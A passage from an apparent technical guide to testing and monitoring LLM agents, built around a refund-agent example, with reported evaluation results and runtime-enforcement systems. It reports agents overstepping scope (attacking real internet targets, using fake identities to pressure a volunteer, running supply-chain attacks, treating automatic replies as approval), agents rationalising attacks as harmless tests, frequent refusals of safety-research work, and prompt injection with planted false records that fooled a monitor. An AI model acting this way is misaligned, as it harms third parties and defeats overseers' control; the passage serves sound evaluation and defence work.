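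One tool call can also produce several log entries. A refund might have separate entries for when the agent sends the request, when the bank accepts it and when the shop updates its accounts. If the supervisor's approval arrives between the first and second entries, the verdict depends on which entry the labeller treats as the refund. The request is the sensible choice for R2, because the agent couldn't withdraw it after sending it. For R3, the shop might prefer to count the 10 minutes from when the bank accepts the request.

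Two different events can also share a timestamp. If the log records only minutes, an approval and a refund could both appear at 09:05. The run then passes under ¬refund W approval, which doesn't require the approval to come strictly earlier, but fails under the earlier formula for R2, which requires time(a) < t. The judge could tell which event came first if the log included sequence numbers.

Timestamps from different machines may give the wrong order of events as well as the wrong duration. If the payment system's clock is 90 seconds slow, it records a refund made at 09:06:30 as 09:05:00. An approval given at 09:06:00 then appears to come after the refund, so the monitor rejects the run even though the agent complied with R2. The shop could avoid relying on clocks by having the payment system record, with each refund, the number of the approval it received.

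Time zones and daylight saving affect longer time limits. When the clocks go forward overnight, an approval given at 08:30 on Saturday is 23.5 hours old at 09:00 on Sunday, so it is still valid under a 24-hour limit. A program that subtracts the local times gets 24.5 hours and wrongly rejects it.

### Agents that take too long to answer

In most simulated tests, the simulation pauses while the agent generates its next action. In Gaia2, the benchmark of smartphone tasks, the clock keeps running in real time while the model generates text. New messages stay in a queue until the model's next turn, so an agent may act on a situation that changed while it was writing its answer.

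Gaia2 has 160 tasks that depend on time, including the one about ordering a cab, and each lasts at most five minutes. Froger and colleagues ran each model three times on every task. The table compares those results with the benchmark's "execution" tasks, which require a series of actions but put little weight on timing:

| Model | Execution tasks passed | Time tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
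| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, extended thinking | 62.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at execution and worse at tasks with deadlines. Claude didn't show this trade-off. Its thinking version wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, and it scored about the same as the non-thinking version on tasks with deadlines.

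To separate failures caused by slowness from other failures, Froger and colleagues repeated the test in an "instant" mode, in which generating text took no simulated time. GPT-5 with high reasoning solved 34.4% of the tasks, up from 0%, and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 26.7%, up from 8.1%. Latency therefore explains about a third of GPT-5's failures, and a faster model would still fail most of the tasks.

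Some of those failures may not have been caused by the model. Certain tasks require several actions at almost the same time, but the test software allowed only one action per step. Rate limits and server failures could have made a model look slow, but the researchers stopped the clock during each response and then moved it forward by a simulated generation time.

All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more capable, so the scores are a better guide to how latency affects a verdict than to what agents can do now. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should handle routine steps quickly and save long reasoning for difficult ones. The refund agent, for example, could send the confirmation from a template as soon as the payment goes through, and reason at length only about whether to approve an exception.

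A pass rate also doesn't show how late an agent was. Gaia2's verifier fails an agent that orders the cab 30 seconds after the target time, just as it fails one that never orders it. If the verifier also recorded how many seconds early or late each timed action was, the developer could tell these failures apart, then try a faster model for the first agent and look for a forgotten instruction in the second.

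## Judging whether a run was safe

The refund agent could send every confirmation on time and still send one to the wrong person. A run is safe, in the ordinary sense, if it causes no unacceptable harm and takes no unacceptable risk of causing it. Safety properties in temporal logic are different because they needn't involve harm.

Risk belongs in the definition because harm often depends on luck. In the refund run, the supervisor approved the payment at 09:06, so the early refund cost the shop nothing, but he could have refused. An oracle that checked only for damage would pass this run and others like it until one caused damage.

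### From a hazard to a check

A hazard is a way in which the agent could cause harm. To turn one into a check, a designer works out which event would cause the harm, which record would show that event, and what distinguishes it from harmless events that look similar. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model in browsing and office settings, its examples of destructive actions were unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and the circumvention of controls. For the refund agent, five hazards might lead to these checks:

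| Hazard | Example | What the check compares | Likely source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action outside the agent's authority | Agent changes a customer's bank details | Each action with the permissions the shop granted | Permissions broader than the shop meant |
| Data reaching the wrong party | Agent sends an invoice to another customer | The data's owner with the recipient | Data without a recorded owner |
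| Irreversible effect | Agent deletes an order's history | The action with a list of those that need a backup or approval first | Actions that are reversible only for a while |
| Harmful content | Agent tells a customer to open a mains charger | The message with safety guidance, using a language-model judge | Advice that is dangerous only for this product |
| Side effect the task didn't need | Agent cancels the customer's other orders | Changes in the shop's records with those the task needed | Changes other people made at the same time |

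Whether an action is reversible can depend on timing. The shop can't recall a message once the customer has read it, and the bank may let the shop recall refunds only until 18:00. The shop would then have almost nine hours to notice a mistaken refund made at 09:05 but only a minute to notice one made at 17:59. A check could require approval for any refund that the shop would have less than an hour to recall.

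To find side effects, a program can compare the shop's records before and after the run. Other staff may change records in the meantime, so the log has to record who made each change. The program also needs a list of the changes the task required. The ARE verifier gets this from a worked solution and fails any run with extra write actions. For a standing policy, the shop could instead list the records that each type of task may change. A refund task might be allowed to change the payment, the order's status and the message log. An agent that also corrected a misspelt street name would then fail, even if the customer welcomed the correction.

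### Following one customer's data

R4 forbids the agent from revealing one customer's data to another. A data-flow check labels each piece of data with its owner when a tool returns it, then tracks where the agent sends it. Kekatos and colleagues' graph of casualty records and computers works this way.

Data is harder to trace through a language model, because anything the model has read could influence any later message, and the log doesn't show which sentence came from which record. A strict check therefore fails every later message in a conversation once the agent has opened another customer's record. A text check instead searches each message for other customers' names, addresses and order numbers.

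Suppose the agent is helping the customer who placed order 204, while order 118 belongs to somebody else. The delivery note on order 204 is a free-text field, where the driver has written that he left the parcel with Daniel Okafor, a retired teacher at number 12. Okafor is also a customer of the shop. The two checks would judge five possible runs as follows:

| Orders opened | Message to the customer | Data-flow check | Text check | Correct verdict on R4 |
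| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 204 | "Your refund is on its way." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 118, 204 | "Your refund is on its way." | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 204 | "The driver left it with Daniel Okafor at number 12." | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 118, 204 | "Someone on your street returned the same lamp on Monday." | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 204 | "The retired teacher at the end of your road has it." | Pass | Pass | Fail |

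In the third run, the agent opened only the right customer's record, but a name had leaked into that record through the delivery note. If the shop fails a run whenever either check fails, it catches the third and fourth runs. It also wrongly rejects the second, where the agent opened a file it didn't need but revealed nothing from it. The shop may want a separate clause against opening unneeded files, since R4 covers only revealing data.

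The fifth run passes both checks because the message contains no name and the note came from the right record. The designer could treat every free-text field as having an unknown owner, but then the data-flow check would be undecided on nearly every order with a delivery note. A language-model judge that read the note and the message together might catch the leak, but it would also make mistakes. The text check can also reject good runs. If the shop has customers called Rose and May, a search for first names would flag "you may keep the rose-coloured lamp".

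### Actions that nobody listed

No list of hazards can include everything that "do no harm" forbids. Sending a parcel to a new address helps a customer who has moved, but could endanger her if a violent former partner made the request. Agents can also combine harmless actions in harmful ways, and a tool that runs any command has unlimited uses.

The designer therefore needs a rule for unlisted actions. One option is to forbid only listed actions and pass everything else. Another is to allow only listed actions and fail everything else. The third is to ask a judge about anything on neither list. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 runs contain an unlisted action, and that the action is harmful in six of them. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the three rules give these errors:

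| Rule for unlisted actions | False acceptances, of 6 harmful runs | False rejections, of 54 harmless runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass them | 6 | 0 |
| Fail them | 0 | 54 |
| Ask a judge | 1.2 on average | 5.4 on average |

Compared with failing all unlisted actions, using the judge avoids about 49 false rejections but adds 1.2 false acceptances. Failing them all is the better rule only if one missed harm hurts the shop more than about 40 false rejections do. That may be true of leaked addresses but probably not of unnecessary notes in a file. The calculation also makes the judge look better than it is, because people measure its error rates on cases they have already thought of, and unlisted actions are mostly cases they haven't.

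Errors also occur with allowed actions. If the shop allows "send messages to customers", that permission covers a message that includes someone else's address. Allowed actions should therefore still go through the other checks.

### Access is not authority

The scope of a task is the set of targets and actions that somebody has authorised, and it is usually narrower than what the agent's tools allow. For example, the refund agent's login may open every customer's file, but the shop may not have authorised the agent to read them all.

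The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to apply this distinction in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. AISI had switched on internet access so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

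In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, and he refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so it assessed the actions by the harm they could have done. The evaluation had no monitoring for such behaviour, but AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff then reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading.

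OpenAI (2026) explains how AISI decided that the two actions by OpenAI's model were unsanctioned. The instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. The two actions involved real accounts and services outside those networks, and the task didn't require them. But AISI hadn't given the agents rules for using the internet, so its judgment depended partly on what it had intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise defines unsanctioned actions by the evaluation's intended scope.

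Deceiving a volunteer is unacceptable under any plausible reading of the instructions, but two reviewers who had only the instructions might disagree about whether opening an account with an outside service is acceptable.

### An attack that nobody requested

In September, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where it could do no damage. The researchers ran each of 100 written scenarios five times. In a typical scenario, the agent faced a difficult security task, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another language model simulated the result of every tool call, including replies from people outside the test. The researchers again switched off the developer's cyber filters.

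The researchers wanted to know whether the agent would attempt a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software it depends on, when nothing in the instructions suggested one. Language-model judges graded the runs, using prompts that the researchers had refined and checked against human review. The researchers also sorted the agents' behaviour into stages. They counted creating a fake identity, influencing a reviewer or submitting malicious code as an effect outside the scope, but not research or preparation on the agent's own machine.

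GPT-6 Astra reached the last of these stages in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios. The rates include attempts that the simulated software maintainer blocked. Some agents were stuck at an earlier stage when their budget ran out, so a longer test might have given higher rates. A low rate can therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as restraint.

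The wording of the scope made a large difference. One set of instructions that Souly and colleagues reproduce doesn't list the public internet as either in scope or out of scope. An oracle that forbade only the targets listed as out of scope would have passed the attacks, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The researchers then added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." On the ten scenarios that had most often led to violations in early tests, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Those four runs are also the easiest to judge, because the agent broke a written rule.

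On the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The software always sent the same automatic reply, telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the agent treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. A check on authority therefore has to record who granted a permission and for what, as R2 does by requiring a supervisor's approval.

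Even a written scope can point to the wrong target. In another incident that OpenAI describes, the testing company Irregular gave a fictional target the same name as a real website. Irregular had told the agent that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and the agent broke into the real site. A check that compared only the target's name with the instructions would have passed that action.

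### Scoring safety and success together

An agent that does nothing will never leak an address, so it would get full marks on a test that scored only safety. A test therefore also has to measure whether the agent did its job.

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, has two checks for each security test. In each test, a user gives the agent a task, and an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email. The first check is whether the agent completed the user's task. The second is whether it avoided doing what the attacker wanted, so an agent that does nothing passes it but fails the first.

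Agent-SafetyBench, also from 2024, covers a wider range of harms with 2,000 test cases. Dantas and colleagues report that none of the 16 agents in its original tests scored above 60%. Those agents are now old, so the score is more useful as a starting point than as a description of current agents.

For a combined measure, Dantas and colleagues use the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed both correctly and safely / all tasks

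An oracle has to check each run for both success and safety, because separate rates for the two don't determine how often an agent succeeds safely. If an agent completes 80% of tasks and is safe in 90%, its safe success rate could be anything from 70% to 80%, depending on how many of the unsafe runs succeeded. Unsafe runs will often succeed if the agent gets its results by breaking rules.

The combined rate also hides something. Consider 100 runs by each of three fictional agents:

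| Agent | Done and safe | Done but unsafe | Not done but safe | Not done and unsafe | Safe success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Reckless | 70 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 70% |

The cautious agent leaves 30 requests for a person to handle, while the reckless one causes 30 unsafe runs. A shop would want all four counts before choosing between the agents. The shop also has to count a correct refusal as "done", or an agent will lose marks for declining to refund somebody else's order.

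AISI encountered a milder form of the idle agent when it tested whether coding assistants would sabotage research on AI safety. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the work. A run in which the agent refuses to start provides little evidence about whether it would sabotage work it accepted.

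### What zero violations shows

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 test runs without breaking R4. Its true violation rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the agent's violation rate is about 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, a rate of 1% would mean about 100 leaks a month, so 300 clean runs are weak reassurance. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs.

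The calculation depends on three conditions that tests often break:

- **Independent runs:** If the 300 runs consist of 60 scenarios repeated five times, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the shop has only 60 independent results. The bound rises to 4.9%.
- **An oracle that catches every violation:** With a sensitivity of 0.80, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. For a type of leak that the oracle never detects, such as the remark about the retired teacher, clean runs provide no bound at all.
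- **A chance to fail:** If only 30 of the runs gave the agent access to another customer's data, the bound for runs of that kind is 9.5%. Refusals reduce the number of useful runs in the same way.

A small sample of runs without violations is weak evidence that a model is safe. In AISI's July runs, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no violations, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs give an upper bound of 28% on a model's violation rate, which is higher than the 21% observed for Mythos 5. The results therefore can't show that any one of those five models was safer than Mythos 5.

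Some of these runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's violations was using a login token that another company's agent had left there, which it couldn't have done without the earlier run.

### Why test runs may not resemble use

The bound applies to the kind of runs in the test. Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence comes from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. It supports a claim about the system in use only to the extent that each of these matches reality. Published results for two OpenAI models show how much the choice of test can matter:

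| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, cheating study | Attempts to cheat in cyber evaluations | 12.6% of tests | Not reported |
| AISI, July incident | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | Not reported |
| AISI, September | Simulated attack that reached the last stage | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

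The cheating figure comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), which reports that AISI counts an agent as cheating if it tries to complete its task through forbidden or out-of-scope actions. The last row comes from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article in which the security company Socket quotes OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's test and AISI's September test rank the two models in opposite orders. Both rankings could be right, because the tests measured different things, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's 0% would have drawn the wrong conclusion about AISI's scenarios.

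AISI's 29.2% isn't a forecast for ordinary use either. The researchers asked for scenarios likely to produce the behaviour, based them on earlier incidents and removed a safeguard that would probably have blocked much of it. But they looked for only one kind of violation, and an agent could cause harm in many ways that nobody has tested yet.

#### When the model suspects a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual because it is being watched, which would make the test too lenient, or worse because it believes that no real person can get hurt, which would make the test too harsh.

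GPT-6 Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified attacking by saying they were fake. Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to its high attack rate, but they can't say how much. Some of its reasons were false. For example, it called a string fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the string had 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

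*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July evaluation in a simulation and found a similar pattern. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

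A practical reason for that advice is that a model can be wrong about whether its environment is real. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, an evaluation told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when it was connected to the real internet. An agent that behaves safely only when it believes the consequences are real can cause harm when it wrongly believes they are not.

An evaluator could try to exclude the runs in which a model mentions being tested, but would first have to find them. Souly and colleagues' tools sometimes missed such remarks when they analysed whole transcripts, so the researchers had each message and block of reasoning assessed separately. OpenAI measures how often a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, a related behaviour, but counts only cases where the model writes this reasoning down. Neither method would detect a model that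 recognised a test without writing that it had.

Finally, the agent changes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December 2026 AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. That test measured how well the models could break in, not whether they stayed within scope, so it doesn't update the 29.2%. Likewise, if the shop moved its refund agent to a new model, the 300 clean runs would describe the old agent, and the shop would have to repeat them.

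## Monitoring and blocking actions while an agent runs

Test runs can't cover every situation the refund agent will meet, so the shop may also want to check the agent's actions while it runs. A runtime monitor judges these actions one at a time. If it receives an action before it takes effect, the monitor can block an early refund instead of reporting it afterwards.

### One tool call, step by step

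Suppose the agent tries to refund $250 on order 204 at 09:05, a minute before the supervisor's approval. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, software that connects monitors to agents. With AgenticRV in place, the call would go through five steps:

1. An adapter, which is a wrapper around the refund tool, holds the call. It records an event with an identifier, a source, a type, a time and the details of the call.
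2. The labeller selects the fields that the monitor needs and converts them into the monitor's input, here "refund over $200 requested on order 204".
3. The monitor updates its state, which includes the approvals it has received so far. It has none for order 204.
4. The monitor returns a verdict. Monitors may use different vocabularies, so AgenticRV converts each verdict to permit, reject, inconclusive or error.
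5. A policy that the shop has chosen combines the verdicts of all monitors and selects a reaction. The adapter carries it out and records the outcome as a new event.

The simplest reactions are to allow the call or block it. A system can also replace the call, ask a person or abort the run. Asking a person suits R2, because the supervisor's answer can supply the missing approval. AgenticRV's own adapters can allow, log, block or replace a call, so the shop would have to add the other two reactions itself.

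A monitor's options depend on where the adapter is placed. If the adapter wraps the refund tool, the monitor can hold the call. If the adapter only receives a message that the payment has gone through, the monitor can alert somebody but can't stop the refund. As with identity checks, the monitor should get approvals from the system that records them, not from the agent's claims.

### What the monitor has to see

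A monitor usually receives only part of the record, for privacy or speed. Ferrando gives a condition for when that part is enough. Let τ and τ′ be any two histories that could occur, obs(τ) the part of τ that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) the correct answer under the rule. The view is sufficient if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

If two histories look the same to the monitor but require different answers, no monitor with that view can be right about both.

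Under reading A of R2, the supervisor must have approved this particular refund. If the labeller drops order numbers, an approval for order 118 followed by a refund on order 204 looks the same as a properly approved refund. The monitor must then either permit both, letting a violation through, or reject both, blocking a valid refund. The monitor doesn't need the supervisor's password or the customer's messages, so the labeller can leave those out.

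Ferrando tested this with an agent that was allowed to send a report about an incident only after somebody had approved a report on that incident. The scripted test contained six forbidden reports and two permitted ones. With the full view, two monitors together judged all eight correctly. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the temporal monitor's view, one forbidden report went out. When he removed the events from the part of the system that recorded approvals, the monitors blocked both permitted reports.

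Another of Ferrando's tests shows why it can help to give two monitors different evidence. One monitor checked approvals and their order but didn't receive the text of a report. The other read the text and the destination but had no information about approvals. Each monitor alone missed two of six forbidden actions. Together they missed none, and they blocked none of 28 permitted actions. In one case, a labeller had wrongly marked a report as containing no secrets. The first monitor relied on that label, but the second found the secret in the text. Ferrando wrote these cases to show that the monitors can work together, so they don't measure how often real agents would get past the pair.

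### Attempts and effects

If the monitor blocks the refund at 09:05, the agent has attempted a violation but no money has moved. A monitor that doesn't distinguish attempts from effects can later block good refunds.

Suppose the monitor uses the rule ¬refund W approval ("no refund until approval") and the labeller counts every request as a refund. The request at 09:05 makes the formula permanently false. The supervisor approves at 09:06, and the agent sensibly tries again at 09:07:

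| Time | Event | Monitor that never recovers | Gate that judges the current request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:05 | Agent requests refund | Violated, blocks | No approval, blocks |
| 09:06 | Supervisor approves | Still violated | Stores the approval |
| 09:07 | Agent requests refund again | Still violated, blocks | Valid approval, allows |

The never-recovering monitor correctly reports that the agent made a forbidden request. But the shop needs to know whether to allow the request at 09:07, which complies with R2. If the monitor uses a single copy of the rule for all orders, one refused attempt blocks every later large refund, including those for other customers.

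Ferrando's alternative is to ask whether the pending action is acceptable after the actions that were actually completed. With *u* for the completed sequence, *x* for the pending action and *L* for the set of sequences that the rule permits, the gate allows *x* only if

ux ∈ L

For R2, the sequence must also include approvals and their times. The refused attempt isn't part of *u*, so it doesn't affect the decision at 09:07. The shop can keep it in a separate audit log, since repeated attempts may be a sign that something is wrong with the agent.

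Resetting the monitor after each refusal can delete an approval, just as TRAC's resets could delete a deadline. Suppose a supervisor has approved the refund on order 204, and the agent then requests an unapproved refund on order 118. If the monitor blocks that request and resets, it loses the approval for order 204 and blocks that refund too.

### When blocking prevents every violation

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps the completed actions within the rule if four conditions hold. Each can fail in the refund shop:

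- Every action passes through an adapter that can hold it. This fails if the agent can run its own code and contact the payment system directly.
- The system checks and releases actions one at a time. Suppose the shop forbids refunding an order twice, and two copies of the agent request the same refund at once. If the gate checks both requests before it releases either, both pass.
- The gate has to give its verdict before release, and it rejects every action that would break the rule. This fails if the labeller mistakes "approval requested" for an approval.
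- A rejection, or a failure of the gate, always stops the action. This fails if the adapter lets a call through when the monitor doesn't answer.

The proof starts before the agent has acted, when it has broken no rule. Blocking an action leaves the sequence of completed actions unchanged, and a released action has passed a check that rejects every violation. Therefore, no step can make a compliant sequence non-compliant.

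Blocking works for rules that forbid an action, but it can't make the agent send the confirmation that R3 requires. A monitor could remind the agent at minute eight, or the shop's software could send the message itself.

### AgentSpec and Agent-C

Several research groups have designed languages for writing rules, which programmers can use instead of coding a separate check for each rule. In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, a rule has a trigger, a condition and a reaction. R2 might have the trigger "agent requests a refund", the condition "amount over $200 and no approval", and the reaction "block". Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and report that AgentSpec evaluates a rule in milliseconds. They found no time in milliseconds for the other five.

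Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose language is closer to temporal logic. Its rules can require one tool call before or after another, and can compare the details of the two. Part of R2 would be

before(refund(order = o, amount = m), m > 200, c: check_approval(order = p), p == o && output(c) == "granted")

This requires the agent to check the approval for the same order and receive the answer "granted" before it refunds more than $200. The language can specify the order in which events happen but can't measure the time between them, so the shop could cover the 24-hour limit with a state function, a small program that looks up the approval's age just before the refund.

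When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logic. A solver checks whether any continuation of the run could comply with the rules. If so, the call goes ahead; otherwise, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. With open models, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the call, but with commercial models it has to prompt the model again from the start. After a set number of failures, it gives the agent an error message and continues the run.

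Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, AgentSpec and DynaGuard on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether each call follows the written policy. The main measure, called "utility" in the paper, is the safe success rate, meaning the share of tasks that the agent completed while following the policy.

| Agent | Guardrail | Retail: followed policy | Retail: safe success | Airline: followed policy | Airline: safe success |
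| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
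| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

They also wrote 17 hostile tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 29% of the retail cases. With Agent-C as the guardrail, no agent complied in either domain.

The 100% figure holds only if the formal rules match the policy's meaning, the state functions return correct values, and nothing else changes the data between the check and the call. The guarantee covers only tool calls, so an agent could still reveal a customer's address in a message. It also covers only runs that end normally. If an agent stops before doing something a rule requires, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error.

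The airline and retail policies require the customer's agreement before some changes, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records this agreement. If the agent calls the tool when the customer hasn't agreed, it satisfies the formal rule even though it has broken the policy.

AgentSpec's scores also need some caution because Agent-C's developers wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's own developers might have written better ones. Dantas and colleagues cite both AgentSpec's own study and Agent-C's as evidence that enforcement can reach 100% compliance in closed domains.

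Writing such rules takes less work than it used to. For *Soteria* (2026), another system that enforces formal rules, it took a few hours for each of three benchmarks' policies, mostly spent reading the policy and checking generated rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules for Agent-C, a small Qwen3 agent got the same scores as with handwritten rules. This result is encouraging but covers only one policy and one agent.

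### Estimating the chance of a violation

The systems above judge the agent's current action. Others estimate what the agent will probably do next. TRAC does this by sampling continuations. ProbGuard instead models the agent as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and learns those probabilities from earlier runs.

For example, suppose the refund agent is waiting for an approval. In past runs, the approval came next 60% of the time, the agent checked again and kept waiting 30% of the time, and it issued the refund early 10% of the time. The probability *x* of an eventual early refund includes the chance that it happens after more waiting:

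x = 0.10 + 0.30x, so x = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%

The shop could have the monitor alert a supervisor whenever this figure exceeds 10%.

According to Dantas and colleagues, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead in driving tests, without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of its tasks. These results come from one study, and 15.84 seconds is the longest warning, not a typical one. The method needs past runs from the same setting, so its estimates could be poor after the shop changes the agent's model or its policy.

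*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning a Markov decision process while the agent runs. This model separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. After each update, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the highest chance of success that any sequence of choices offers, or the smallest expected number of steps needed. A very large number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, and the system can end the run.

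AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani shows how to connect it to an agent that repairs software, but doesn't measure whether it prevents failures. Developers also have to define the states by hand, and a poor choice can hide the risk. If the "waiting for approval" state covers both $50 and $500 refunds, the 14% is an average over cases that R2 treats differently.

### Replaying recorded attacks

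Researchers can compare monitors without much effort by running them on traces from existing benchmarks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads. It also uses STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which several tool calls that look harmless on their own lead up to a harmful one.

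They wrote five general rules in temporal logic. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- turning off a protection
- committing money
- sending data outside
- changing a device or setting

The monitor MonPoly and two other checkers, one of them formally verified, gave the same total on STAC, so a bug in the monitor is unlikely to have caused those results.

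| Runs | Number | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, runs without an attack | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |

A false alarm rate of 29.3% on harmless runs is too high for automatic blocking. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained a successful attack, these rates would give about 70 correct alarms and 2,900 false ones. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules only to choose runs for human review.

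The logic contributed little to these results because the traces record almost no approvals. AgentDojo's runs contain none, since the user writes one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment, as would a list of risky words.

The rules became more useful when the traces held relevant history. On the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flagged only payments to accounts that hadn't appeared in earlier banking data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

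But an attacker can write false history. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a bank record and named the attacker's account, the monitor missed 94% of the attacks it had previously caught. They then changed the rule to trust an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the monitor caught as many attacks as before with no more false alarms. An attacker who controlled the banking tool itself could still get past this rule.

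The study's labeller mistakenly treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and hence as an approval. This matched "invite_user_to_slack", so inviting somebody to the chat program Slack counted as approval of everything the agent did afterwards. Correcting this and a similar error, in which the labeller misread tools that only look things up, raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced false alarms.

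#### What a recording can't show

A monitor can prevent harm only if it raises an alarm before the harmful call runs. On the successful AgentDojo attacks, the rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and at that call in another 17.7%. A monitor that holds each call until it has been checked could act in time in both groups, but one that reads each call in the log after it has run would be too late for the 17.7%.

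Even an early alarm in a recorded run doesn't show that blocking would have worked, because the recording doesn't include the agent's response to being blocked. A live agent might give up, ask the user or try another route. For the same reason, a false alarm in a recording doesn't show how much harm blocking would have done. Blocking a payment in a harmless run might ruin the task, or the agent might get the user's approval and finish a minute later.

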